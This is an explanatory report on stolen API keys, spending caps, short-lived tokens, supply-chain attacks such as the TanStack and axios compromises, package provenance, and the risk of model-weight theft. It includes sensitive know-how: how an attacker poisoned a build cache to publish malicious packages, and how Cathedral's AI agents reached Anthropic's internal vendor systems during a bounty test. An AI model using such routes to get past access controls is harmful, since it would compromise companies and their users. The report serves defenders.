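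Using separate keys for separate projects also limits the damage from a stolen key. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* recommends different keys for development, testing and live products, so that the owner can cancel one without stopping the others. A company that uses one key everywhere can't cut off a thief without taking all its products offline. With separate keys, the owner can also tell from the usage records which one leaked.

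Anthropic lets customers tie a key to one workspace, a division of the account with its own members and limits. A key without that restriction has all the permissions of the person or service account behind it. According to Anthropic, its interface for administering the whole organization accepts only keys not tied to a workspace. An administrator who needs a key for everyday coding should therefore tie it to a workspace, so that a thief who copied it could use the model but not change the organization's settings.

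### Spending caps

AI companies' own spending caps apply without any action by the customer. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists a monthly cap for each of its three standard usage tiers. An organization that reaches its cap gets errors until the next month begins or it moves to a higher tier. Customers can set a lower limit for the whole organization or for a workspace. A workspace without its own limit can spend up to the organization's limit. Customers can't set a limit for the default workspace, so anyone with a key created there, even for a quick test, can spend up to the organization's limit.

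Google's spending caps rise as customers pay more, and Google automatically moves accounts that qualify to the next tier. A customer who was comfortable with a $250 cap may later have a $2,000 cap without choosing it. A thief's spending may help an account qualify if Google charges the owner's card before anybody notices the theft.

Customers can add a lower cap for each project, but Google's billing data can be about ten minutes late. Customers are responsible for what they spend during the delay, according to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*. At $32 a minute, a ten-minute delay adds $320. Long batch jobs and agent sessions can also run past a project cap.

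Google Cloud offers a similar cap on Gemini and a few other services. According to its *Manage spend cap budgets*, each cap covers one service in one project for a calendar month. Google emails billing administrators and project owners when spending passes 50%, 80% and 100% of the cap. At 100%, it blocks new requests but lets those already running finish.

A spending cap applies to the thief's requests and the owner's alike, so when the thief reaches it, the owner's products stop working too. A company whose chatbot sells tickets might lose more money from a day offline than the thief would have spent. This may be why companies leave optional caps off or set them high. Giving each project its own cap makes the choice easier, because a theft from an experimental project then can't take the chatbot offline.

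Few of these caps are daily, but Anthropic's gateway for companies that use Claude Code can limit each developer's spending by the day. One of Anthropic's examples limits every contractor to $100 a day, which a thief at Sysdig's rate would use up in just over three minutes.

### Addresses, expiry and short-lived tokens

Relays need stolen keys to work from their own computers. An address restriction makes a key work only from listed network addresses, so a relay could not use a copied key unless it also controlled a computer at one of those addresses. Anthropic and Google both offer this restriction, but customers have to turn it on. It suits servers, whose addresses seldom change, better than developers who work from different places.

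Expiry limits how long a thief can use a key that nobody knows is missing. Anthropic asks customers to choose an expiry when they create a key, from three hours to "Never", though an organization can set a maximum that rules out "Never". Nobody can change the expiry afterwards, so a thief can't extend it. Anthropic also advises replacing keys about every 90 days. That helps against a thief who reads data quietly for months, but it does little about large bills, because a key stolen halfway through the period would still work for 45 days and a fast thief can run up a large bill in one night.

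Personal keys at Anthropic also stop working when their owner leaves the organization. Its older workspace keys aren't tied to an individual, so they keep working after their creator leaves.

For programs that run on servers, the strongest option is to have no stored key at all. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offer this under the name workload identity federation. The process, as OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes it, has four steps:

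1. The platform that runs the program, such as a cloud service or GitHub's build system, issues a signed token saying which program is asking.
2. The program sends that token to the AI company.
3. The AI company checks the signature and compares the token with rules that the customer's administrator has written, for instance that the request must come from one particular code repository.
4. If it matches, the company returns an access token that expires soon afterwards.

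In OpenAI's example the access token lasts an hour, so a thief who copied one could spend at most $1,920 at Sysdig's rate. The program can't renew it without a fresh token from its platform, and OpenAI's guide for programs on Amazon's cloud limits that platform token to 300 seconds. Customers can also give the access token fewer permissions than the service account it acts for.

Anthropic made its version of workload identity federation generally available on 17 June 2026, as described in *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*. It should help most on build servers, which made up most of the machines in the Shai-Hulud 2 data. Trusted publishing applies the same idea to package registries.

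These tokens are only as safe as the credentials and rules used to issue them. Anthropic warns that if a long-lived cloud key can request identity tokens, a thief can steal that key instead. OpenAI advises administrators to match identities exactly. A rule that accepts every repository a company owns would give access to anyone who took over the least protected one.

Developers' own computers usually have no such platform identity. People log in through a browser, and their tools keep a refresh token, which can obtain new access tokens without another login. A thief who copies the refresh token can therefore get new access tokens after the stolen one expires. The short life of the access token did almost nothing to protect the victims of codexui-android, the add-on for OpenAI's Codex that stole login tokens for a month. *Popular Codex package caught exfiltrating authentication credentials*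 (Çelebi, 2026) reports that the stolen file held both kinds of token and that, according to the Aikido researcher Charlie Eriksen, the refresh token doesn't expire.

### Sessions tied to one device

A token that works only on the computer it was issued to would be far less useful to a thief. Google's Device Bound Session Credentials do this for browser logins. The browser creates a secret on the device and has to keep proving to the website that it has the secret, so a session copied to another computer soon fails. According to Okta, Chrome 145 for Windows, released in March 2026, can support this, but each website has to add it too, and adoption is at an early stage.

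Google's earlier defense, introduced in 2024, encrypted sensitive browser data to make it harder for other programs on the computer to read, but infostealer makers quickly found ways around it. Device binding should hold up better because it doesn't depend on keeping the session token secret, though malware that stays on the computer could still use the session from there.

Programs can have a similar protection. OpenAI offers a version of its short-lived tokens that works only when the program also presents a digital certificate. Anthropic issues one-hour tokens to iPhone and Mac apps after Apple's system confirms that the app is genuine and unmodified. Developers then don't have to put an API key inside the app, which is how most of the leaked Gemini keys that Intezer found were exposed.

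### What is on by default

| Provider | On by default | Only if the customer chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Monthly cap for each standard tier; deactivation of keys that GitHub finds in public code | Lower caps; expiry; allowed addresses; short-lived tokens |
| OpenAI | Monthly limit set by tier | Enforcement of a lower limit; short-lived tokens; certificates |
| Google (Gemini API) | Monthly cap by tier, except for invoiced accounts; new AI Studio keys limited to Gemini; fast blocking of keys that Google detects as leaked | Caps for each project; allowed addresses |

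The defaults mostly protect against the largest bills and the most careless leaks. A key created with the default settings usually works from anywhere and can be used to spend up to the account's limit.

The large cloud services have had finer controls for longer. Amazon Web Services says customers who use Claude through its platform can rely on the access policies, roles and audit records they already have there. Programs on Microsoft's Azure can request tokens without storing a long-lived secret, according to OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for Microsoft Azure*. These controls help only customers who set them up. For example, according to Google Cloud's *Manage API keys*, its general-purpose keys were unrestricted by default as of April 2026, although Google now requires at least one restriction on new keys.

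### Deleted keys that keep working

Some Google API keys could keep working for several minutes after they were deleted, so deleting a stolen key might not stop the thief immediately. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) describes ten trials for the security company Aikido. In each, the researchers created a key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until Google had rejected them for several minutes. The deleted keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes, with the shortest lasting nearly eight minutes and the longest nearly 23.

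A deletion reaches Google's servers at different times, so some still accept the key after others reject it. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Requests from a machine in Asia failed more often than requests from the United States or Europe. Customers could not see any of this. The key disappeared from their list, and Google told them it could no longer be used to make requests.

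The $736 in the first table is the bill if Google accepts every request for 23 minutes. Many failed in practice, so the bill would probably be lower unless the thief sent more requests to make up for it. But ten trials probably didn't include the worst case, and Leon advises owners to assume that a deleted key works for 30 minutes. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer whose charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes after he deleted all his keys. Either the lag or late billing records could explain that.

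Google first closed Aikido's report as "won't fix", apparently because it regarded the delay as a known property of the system. On 22 May 2026 it reopened the report as a P0 bug, its most urgent category. Leon found that keys in Gemini's newer format stopped working about a minute after deletion, and service account keys after about five seconds. Moving Gemini customers to the newer keys should remove most of the delay for them. The older keys had the same delay with Maps and the database service BigQuery, so customers of those services need Google to fix the delay.

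Deleting a stolen key may not end the theft if the key has broad permissions. Leon cites earlier research by Eduard Agavriloae, who found that deleted Amazon keys worked for about four more seconds, long enough to create new credentials. Four seconds of model use costs about $2 at $32 a minute, but a new credential could keep the thief inside the account long after the owner thinks the theft is over. The owner should delete the stolen key and also check for keys that nobody recognizes.

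### Finding leaked keys

Many owners don't know that their key has leaked. Secret scanning looks for text in the format of a known type of key, and some services can then check whether the key works. GitHub scans the public code on its site and reports the keys it finds to the companies that issued them. It began scanning for Anthropic's keys in August 2024 (GitHub, 2024). Anthropic deactivates any key that GitHub reports and emails the owner. GitHub's paying security customers can also block such keys from entering their private code.

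BestHub's *Why Your API Keys Are Leaking on GitHub*, a secondary source, reports that about 29 million secrets of all kinds reached public GitHub in 2025. GitGuardian counted over a million for AI services alone. BestHub also reports that 65% of the companies on Forbes' list of 50 leading AI companies had working keys visible on GitHub. According to GitGuardian's *Claude API Key*, Claude keys turn up 7.12 times in every million code changes.

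It is harder to tell how long a leaked key stays valid, because most studies test each key once. Of the secrets that GitGuardian found in tool server settings on GitHub, 8.8% still worked. GitGuardian's sample included database passwords, which no outside company can cancel for the owner. Of the AI keys that Intezer found in files on VirusTotal, many of them old, about 0.5% still worked. Neither figure measures how long a typical key lasts.

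Owners often act when told that their keys are exposed. After Chen and colleagues reported the skills with keys written into their files, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases. Some of those keys may still work, though, because deleting a key from a file doesn't cancel it.

Automatic revocation has to be quick to help much. Unit 42 saw exposed credentials go into a relay within minutes, so a daily scan would usually be too late. Revocation also depends on the key appearing somewhere a scanner looks. GitHub's scan covers GitHub, but the thieves in Truffle Security's cases took keys from public web pages. The malicious JetBrains plugins sent their victims' keys straight to a private server, where no scanner would have found them. When malware steals a key, the owner mostly has to rely on caps, expiry and noticing unusual activity on the account.

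### Where the limits fail

An address restriction checks where a request comes from, but not which program sent it. Malware on a developer's computer can use the key from the permitted address, and malware on a server can request a new short-lived token whenever the old one expires. The thief then has to keep the malware running, which is harder than copying a key and gives the owner more chances to notice. The access is also harder to resell, so these limits do more against the resale market than against an intruder targeting a particular company.

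A hijacked administrator account is worse, because whoever controls it can change the limits. Unit 42 warns that attackers can do this with a stolen developer account if it has enough privileges. Google Cloud's caps have a similar weakness, because once somebody with the right permission lifts a cap that has taken effect, it normally stays off for the rest of the month. The warning emails are some protection, since nobody can change who receives them while the cap exists.

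The AI company's cap is harder for a hijacker to remove than one the customer set, because raising it means qualifying for a higher tier or asking the company. For a large customer, though, that cap may be $100,000 or more. Customers can reduce the risk by giving few people permission to change limits and having those people do so from a separate account that they never use on a machine full of extensions and packages.

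A gateway reduces one risk but adds another. Developers' laptops need only a credential for the gateway, not a provider's key, and a thief who steals that credential can't spend past the developer's cap. Unit 42 recommends gateways, and its parent company sells one. But Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* says that the company's gateway uses one shared credential for everyone's requests by default. The gateway enforces the individual caps, so a thief who stole the shared credential could avoid them by going directly to the provider. The attack on LiteLLM was dangerous for the same reason.

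Tools that cancel keys can create this problem too. GitGuardian's automatic revocation for Claude requires an Anthropic administrator's key, which a company has to protect more carefully than the keys it is used to cancel.

A gateway is probably an improvement for a company with hundreds of developers, because one server is easier to guard well than hundreds of laptops. This holds only if the company runs the gateway as a sensitive system, with few packages, fixed versions and its own spending cap at the provider. If the gateway uses short-lived tokens to reach the provider, it holds no permanent key to steal, but an intruder who controlled it could still send requests until somebody shut it down.

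## Proving where software came from

Caps, expiry dates and short-lived tokens limit what a thief can do with a stolen key. Many of the thefts began with software the victim thought was genuine, so a computer that could detect an altered release might prevent some of them. Code signing, provenance attestations and trusted publishing are the three main ways software companies and registries can help.

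### Who signs what

To sign a program, a company computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a private key that only the company holds. The user's computer hashes the file it received and uses the company's public key to check the result against the signature. If someone has changed the file since the company signed it, the check fails.

The user's computer must also verify whose public key it is using. A certificate, issued by a body that the operating system trusts, ties the key to the company's name. Apple also runs an automated check on Mac apps before release, called notarization. By default, macOS blocks apps that have not been notarized, though users can override this. Notarization gives some protection even when a signing certificate leaks. After the TanStack attack described below exposed OpenAI's certificates, the company worked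 to block any new notarization with them, as it explains in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026).

A private signing key that lasts for years is another secret that malware can steal. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, lets a project sign packages without keeping such a key. The project's build system proves its identity with a short-lived token, and Sigstore issues a certificate that soon expires. The certificate identifies the code repository and release process behind the package. npm has used Sigstore for provenance attestations since 2023 and PyPI since 2024, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026).

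With trusted publishing, a maintainer tells the registry which repository and release process may publish a package, and the registry then accepts a short-lived token from that process. PyPI introduced it in April 2023, and npm followed in July 2025, according to a GitHub statement in Petri's *GitHub Announces New Security Updates to Block NPM Supply Chain Attacks*. On npm, packages published this way get provenance automatically (GitHub, 2025).

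| Method | Who vouches for the software | What gets checked | Attack it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code signing | The company, with its private key | The user's computer checks that the file is unchanged and who signed it | Altering a company's program or imitating the company |
| Provenance attestation | The build system, usually through Sigstore | The user's computer can check which repository and release process made the file | Uploading a package built somewhere else |
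| Trusted publishing | The build system, with a short-lived token | The registry checks the token at upload | Stealing a stored publishing token |

A provenance record is only as reliable as the system that produced it. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a framework that grades build systems for this reason. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels:

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
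|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built, which may be unsigned | Catches mistakes, but anyone can forge it |
| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps signing secrets away from a project's own build steps | Tampering during the build |

### The TanStack attack

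On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm within six minutes. TanStack used trusted publishing, and the attacker got malicious code into its build system rather than stealing an npm token, according to the *Postmortem* that Tanner Linsley wrote for TanStack the same day.

That morning the attacker had submitted a proposed change to the project. The build system automatically ran code from the proposal, which left altered files in storage that the release process also used. The attacker then emptied the proposal and closed it. Almost eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change, which started an ordinary release. The release process loaded the altered files, and the attacker's code used that process's permission to publish.

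The malicious versions carried valid attestations, which correctly named TanStack's repository and release process because the attacker's code had run there. Anyone who checked the attestations would have found nothing wrong, because provenance shows where a package was built, not whether its contents are safe.

The malware searched the computers of people who installed it for cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, SSH keys and npm settings. It also tried to publish infected versions of any packages they maintained. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the companies affected. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the intrusion stayed within the company's GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems.

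TanStack learned of the attack from outside researchers. It says they noticed within about 20 minutes, although in its own timeline the first public report came closer to half an hour after the first malicious version. The attacker's code broke the project's tests, which made the attack easier to spot, and Linsley thinks a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw versions that other packages depend on, so TanStack had to wait for npm's staff to remove nearly all the malicious ones.

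Some developers called trusted publishing a double-edged sword because one release process could publish all 42 packages, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Masiero reports in *After cyberattacks* that TanStack admitted it had been careless, since GitHub had warned for years about the setting that let outsiders' code run. TanStack has removed that setting, switched off the shared storage and pinned the outside add-ons its build system uses.

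### Whether a stricter build system would have helped

Several reports said that the malicious packages had SLSA Level 3 attestations. SLSA (2026) corrected this: npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which doesn't require the platform to isolate one build from another. At Level 3, the proposal's code could not have changed files that the release process later used. SLSA is defending its own framework, but the isolation rule addresses the weakness that the attacker exploited.

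Level 3 has limits too. If a maintainer accepts malicious code into the source, even a perfectly isolated build will package it. On GitHub, a project reaches Level 3 by using a shared build process that it can't alter, so the project's users have to trust whoever controls that process.

SLSA also points out that both release runs behind the malicious versions failed. An alert for any package from a failed run could have caught the attack within minutes.

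An independent party can also rebuild each package from its public source and compare the result with the published version. A clean rebuild of a TanStack package would not have matched the malicious version. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) tested how practical this is in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, a study of 34,005 packages on npm, PyPI, Crates.io and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. Depending on the registry, about 53% to 87% of the rebuilds they completed matched the published package, even when they ignored harmless differences such as timestamps.

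Most of the mismatches had innocent causes, such as different versions of build tools, so a registry that treated every mismatch as an attack would raise many false alarms. In many other cases the researchers could not tell which version of the source to rebuild, and between 14.7% and 42.4% of packages had no valid link to their source code. Rebuilding is more useful for a popular package whose maintainers have made its builds repeatable.

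### What provenance still stops

Defenders of trusted publishing reply that it removes a secret attackers often steal. In a 2025 campaign, attackers altered the build instructions of many GitHub projects to collect stored PyPI publishing tokens. PyPI reports that the attackers obtained some tokens but apparently didn't use them, and it cancelled all the affected tokens.

The defenders can also point to the attack on Ultralytics, an AI image-recognition package, in December 2024. Some of the malicious versions came through the project's own build system, and the attacker uploaded others with an old token that nobody had cancelled. Martin-Jones of Google's open-source security team writes in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that responders could audit what had happened during and after the attack because the project used trusted publishing and attestations.

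Attacks through a project's own trusted publisher still seem to be the exception. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) counted 4,229 malicious versions of 1,654 existing npm packages in security advisories from April 2023 to September 2026. Only 119 (2.8%), from 46 packages, came through the project's own trusted publisher. TanStack's 84 versions probably make up most of the 119.

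The 2.8% figure makes trusted publishing look safer than it is, because most of the attacked packages didn't use it. Only 289 had shown provenance or a trusted publisher before the attack. If the 46 packages were all among those 289, as seems likely, attackers compromised about one in six of the better-protected packages through the build system.

Trusted publishing also doesn't block a stolen password unless the registry refuses every other way of uploading. On 31 March 2026 an attacker took over the npm account of the lead maintainer of axios, a widely used package for making web requests. Earlier releases had come from a trusted publisher, but the attacker uploaded two malicious versions without provenance, and npm accepted them. Only an installer that checked for provenance could have warned users that it was missing.

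Since November 2025, the package manager pnpm has had an optional setting that blocks a version with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro tested this rule on 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks with stolen credentials. It would have flagged 17 of them, including both versions of axios. It could not flag the altered LiteLLM because that project had never published attestations. The rule checks whether evidence is present but not whether it names the right repository, so the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 releases past it by adding evidence of their own.

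Some legitimate releases fail the same check. With the setting on, pnpm could not install the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. One old security fix to semver, a tool for comparing version numbers, caused 14 of those failures. A maintainer had published the fix by hand, without provenance.

A stricter rule could require that the signer never change, but the signer's full identity usually includes the branch or release label. Santos-Grueiro found that comparing full identities raised an alert for 75.8% of the packages with signed releases, while leaving out the branch and label raised one for 13.9%. Checking the repository's name therefore looks more usable. A strict one-day release delay would have kept out 36 of the 41 releases in these attacks, more than pnpm's rule.

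### Why provenance did not protect Cursor's users

In the Cursor incident, the attacker replaced only Cursor's cached copy of the Claude Code extension, so even perfect records at Anthropic or in the public store would have described a different file from the one Cursor's users received.

*Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) argues that a signature can protect against this because it stays with the file through mirrors, proxies and caches. If Cursor's editor had required Anthropic's signature before installing the extension, the altered copy would have failed the check. Cursor later published the hashes of the altered Mac and Windows files, which helped security teams find them. A signature check makes a similar comparison before any code runs.

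The editor would have to refuse unsigned extensions, since otherwise an attacker could leave the signature out. It would also have to know whose signature to expect. If the marketplace signed extensions on the same servers that held the cache, an attacker with access to those servers might have been able to get the altered copy signed too. The publisher's signature is safer here because the attacker could not reach Anthropic's signing systems.

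### Who publishes attestations and who checks them

Measured adoption depends on which packages a study counts. PyPI (2025) reports that more than 50,000 projects use trusted publishing and that more than 20% of files uploaded during the year used it.

| What was counted | Share with attestations | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Popular npm packages with regular releases | 51.4% | Santos-Grueiro |
| Randomly chosen npm packages with regular releases | 25.9% | Santos-Grueiro |
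| Files uploaded to PyPI in 2025 | 17% | PyPI |
| Packages on four registries, latest version | 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry | Solarin and colleagues |

Registries hold huge numbers of packages that nobody has updated for years, which lowers the last figure. The npm samples excluded such packages and so better reflect what a typical project installs. Adoption on PyPI has grown considerably since late 2024, when just over 5% of its top 360 projects published attestations, according to Sigstore. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for editor extensions.

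Far fewer people check attestations than publish them. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned on pnpm's rule, and 37% of those exempted at least one release from it. Private projects may also use the rule, but it is off by default. Some Python developers can record attestation details in a lock file, which lists the exact packages a project uses. They could then notice if a later release lacked the usual attestation, as snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* explains.

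AI coding assistants now install much of this software, and they seem to ignore evidence of where it came from. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) asked assistants to install six research programs in 1,920 trials. Some copies had valid signatures or attestations, some had ones from the wrong signer, and others had none. The assistants opened a signature or attestation in only nine trials and never verified one. In another 216 trials with three stronger models, the most capable model, which cost about $1 per trial, checked nothing.

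The assistants worked from a copy of each project they had already received, so the experiment doesn't show how they treat a package from a registry. But requiring approval before each command did not lead to any checks either, which supports Shan's conclusion that the program running the assistant should do the checking. *Nothing Breaks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real projects, where only 23 of the 9,659 release and build files that AI agents had edited mentioned a tool for verifying signatures.

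### What npm and PyPI changed

npm made most of its changes after the self-spreading attacks of late 2025 and 2026.

| Date | Change at npm or in GitHub's build system |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | npm cancels all its old "classic" tokens, limits logins to two hours and limits publishing tokens to 90 days |
| May 2026 | Staged publishing: a maintainer can require that a person approve each release with a second login factor |
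| June 2026 | GitHub's build system blocks the most common way of running outsiders' code with a project's own rights, and stops less trusted runs from changing shared storage |
| July 2026 | npm 12 no longer runs packages' installation scripts unless the user allows them |
| End of July 2026 | Tokens that skip the second factor can no longer change accounts, maintainers or trusted publishing settings |
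| September 2026 | Trusted publishers can stage releases by default but need the maintainer's permission to publish directly |
| About January 2027 (planned) | Tokens that skip the second factor can no longer publish directly |

The June changes close two of the gaps that the TanStack attacker used. Staged publishing would probably have stopped the attack even with those gaps open, if TanStack had limited its release process to staging. The 84 versions would then have waited in a queue that users could not install from, and the maintainers would have seen releases they had not planned. Linsley had called the lack of review before each release a weakness of trusted publishing. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) announced the feature 11 days after the attack.

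OpenJS Foundation guidance had advised against trusted publishing for high-value packages while npm's controls, including its handling of the second factor, were incomplete. Staged publishing addresses part of that concern, but it depends on the maintainer checking the queue, and someone who approves dozens of packages at a time may not look closely. Since September, the approval button has stayed disabled until npm's malware scan finishes, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

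Turning off installation scripts protects users directly. TanStack's malware ran as soon as someone installed an affected package, so npm 12's default settings would have blocked it. Those settings don't block malicious code that runs only when the developer's program uses the package. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) describes how users can approve the scripts they need.

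Only the milder changes apply automatically. InfoQ (2026) noted in August that staged and trusted publishing were still optional and unevenly adopted. Requiring them would lock out volunteers who publish by hand. The semver fix reached its users that way.

In 2025, PyPI extended trusted publishing to more build systems, including ones that companies run themselves, and it now accepts attestations from every build system it supports. It also asks users with weaker second factors to confirm logins by email. Previews of releases before they go public are not due until 2027, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, a secondary source.

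Makers of build tools can also protect releases after publishing them. The Trivy attackers failed to move one of the version labels because it belonged to an immutable release, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy*. Immutable releases are a GitHub option that stops anyone from changing a release's files or label after publication.

### Signed model files

Companies can sign AI models much as they sign programs. Under a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, the publisher computes a hash of every file in the model's folder and signs the list with an ordinary key, a certificate or Sigstore. Someone who downloads the model can then check that nobody has swapped or altered it. The signature does not prevent theft of the weights or show how the model behaves.

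NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since 2025. But people who run the models still have to set up the signature check at download themselves, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). Some tools check a model's signature before the model starts on a company's servers, but nobody seems to have measured how many companies use them, or what share of publicly available models are signed.

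One obstacle is the size of the largest models, which take up a terabyte or more. With current methods, the time to sign or check a model grows in proportion to its size, as *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) explains. Checking a model every time it moves between servers would be too slow for many companies.

A developer's signature also stops applying when someone changes the model. Many people run compressed versions, which need less memory, but compression produces new files that the original signature doesn't match. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines this gap. Unless whoever compressed the model signs the new files and records which original they came from, users have no cryptographic evidence linking the two versions.

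## What credential theft implies for model weights

A signature on a model file shows that nobody has altered it, but doesn't prevent copying, which is the bigger worry for companies that keep their best models' weights private. In 2026 outsiders got into some internal systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, though neither company has reported losing weights. These incidents are the best public guide to how much a stolen developer credential would help someone steal weights, because they show how far the outsiders got and what barriers remained.

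### The axios attack on OpenAI's signing process

On 31 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of the axios package. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that an automated process for signing the company's Mac apps downloaded and ran one of them the same day. The process had access to the certificate and notarization credentials for four products: the ChatGPT desktop app, the Codex app, the Codex command-line tool and the Atlas browser.

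A thief with those secrets could have made a fake ChatGPT app that Macs accepted as OpenAI's. *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), from the news site Axios, reports that Google linked the wider campaign to a North Korean hacking group.

OpenAI concluded that the attacker probably did not get the certificate, mainly because of when the malicious code ran and when the process loaded the certificate. It still treated the certificate as stolen, so it replaced it, rebuilt its Mac apps and worked with Apple to block new notarizations under the old one. It also hired an outside forensics firm and checked its past notarizations, and found nothing unexpected. OpenAI waited until 8 May to revoke the old certificate fully, because Macs refuse new downloads and first launches of apps signed with a revoked certificate.

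According to OpenAI, the cause was a misconfigured process that chose an outside component by a movable label instead of an exact version and did not wait before using newly released packages. A week earlier, LiteLLM's build system had also chosen the Trivy scanner by a movable label.

### Two employee devices in the TanStack attack

On 11 May, three days after OpenAI's revocation date, an attacker used TanStack's own build system to publish malicious packages. The malware ran on two OpenAI employees' devices, got into some of the internal source code repositories those employees could open, and copied credentials from them. OpenAI says the attacker took only "limited credential material" and no code or other information.

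The repositories also held the certificates for signing OpenAI's apps on Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. OpenAI doesn't say whether the attacker took any of these, but it replaced them all as a precaution. This was the second time in about a month that it had replaced its Mac certificate, and Mac users had to update their apps again by 12 June.

OpenAI isolated the affected systems and accounts, ended the employees' login sessions and replaced every credential in the affected repositories. It also temporarily restricted code deployment. It found no misuse of the stolen credentials and no further access by the attacker. Customers' passwords and API keys were not affected.

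After the axios attack, OpenAI began introducing stricter settings across the company, including a release delay, checks on package provenance and better protection for credentials in its build systems. The rollout was phased, and the two devices did not have the new settings yet. OpenAI says those settings would have prevented the download. The release delay makes this credible, because outside researchers noticed the malicious versions within about half an hour. The provenance checks alone would probably have let the packages through, because their attestations were valid.

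Even a well-funded company can be slow to fix a known weakness. The two attacks were six weeks apart, and OpenAI had identified the missing release delay by 10 April at the latest. A fix has to reach every device, because self-spreading malware can get in through a single unprotected one.

Both accounts come from OpenAI, which has an interest in reassuring its users and has not published the forensics firm's findings. But OpenAI admits embarrassing details in the notices, such as signing certificates kept in source code repositories, and warns customers about theft that it thinks did not happen.

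### Cathedral's test of Anthropic

On 26 October 2026 the startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral did the testing under an Anthropic programme that rewards outside researchers for finding flaws in its systems. The startup works on cybersecurity for the military, and its four founders previously worked for the US Department of Government Efficiency.

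*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through software that Anthropic buys from other companies for sales, human resources and IT. The vendors' names and the flaws are not public. Cathedral's draft report says the agents reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts and internal messages, including some on Slack about Anthropic's advanced models.

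Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral got into a "limited set" of those systems, which held business contacts and some basic user account records. Anthropic said the researchers did not reach weights, source code or users' conversations with Claude. Cathedral's reported list of what its agents reached also includes none of these.

Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off Cathedral's access the same day. It also says Cathedral exaggerated the risk to national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing all of its testing. Cathedral replies that it minimised its access to data.

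Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, also reports Anthropic's statement that the researchers first spent several days trying and failing to break into its software directly. This is compatible with Cathedral's figure of 12 hours if that covers only the route that worked.

Both companies have reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells security and had recently raised $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion. One of its founders, Gavin Kliger, was the Pentagon's chief data officer and reportedly took part in its dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic wants customers to believe that the damage was small.

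Cathedral has not said that it used stolen credentials, so this may not have been a credential theft. The case is still useful because an employee's stolen session token could give an attacker access to the same kinds of systems. Those systems contain a lot of information about how a company builds its models, but not the models themselves.

### Suppliers that hold a model

Attackers have come closer to models by going through other companies. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* reports that Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, to a small group of partners that included Apple and Goldman Sachs. A group of outsiders got in with a contractor's access and guessed where the model was partly from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models. IANS Research's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)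 quotes security expert Jeff Brown, who found the breach "almost disappointing in its ordinariness".

Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of the access, though some headlines suggest it confirmed more. Fortune reported that the group still had access at the time. The group's demonstration to Bloomberg is strong evidence that it could use the model. However, using the model means sending it prompts and reading its answers, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the group could copy the weights.

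The attacker who broke into Fireworks AI used the company's internal credentials to reach some customers' incomplete model weights. Fireworks has not said which models the weights belong to. It mostly runs models whose weights anyone can download, so the attacker may have reached customers' modified versions of those models.

A partial copy of a private model is usually of little use, but if a customer had altered only part of a public model, a thief who got that part could take the rest from the original. The Fireworks case shows that stolen credentials can give access to weights when a company stores them on systems that its ordinary internal credentials can open. It doesn't show that the same would work against the owner of a leading model, which has more reason to isolate its weights.

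### What silence about weight theft proves

In its notices about the two package attacks, OpenAI didn't mention weights, but it said it had found no evidence of harm to its intellectual property, which would include weights. Anthropic's statement that Cathedral did not reach its weights is firmer, because a company that kept few records, or has not finished reading them, can truthfully report that it has no evidence of theft.

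Such statements can also change. Fireworks at first had no evidence of access to customers' models, and reported such access about a month later.

Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the owner finds out only if its records show the copying or the copy turns up somewhere. The public learned of the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model because the files appeared on a file-sharing network. A criminal group might reveal a theft to demand a ransom or find buyers, but a government that stole weights would benefit more from keeping quiet. A victim that discovered the theft might tell only its own government.

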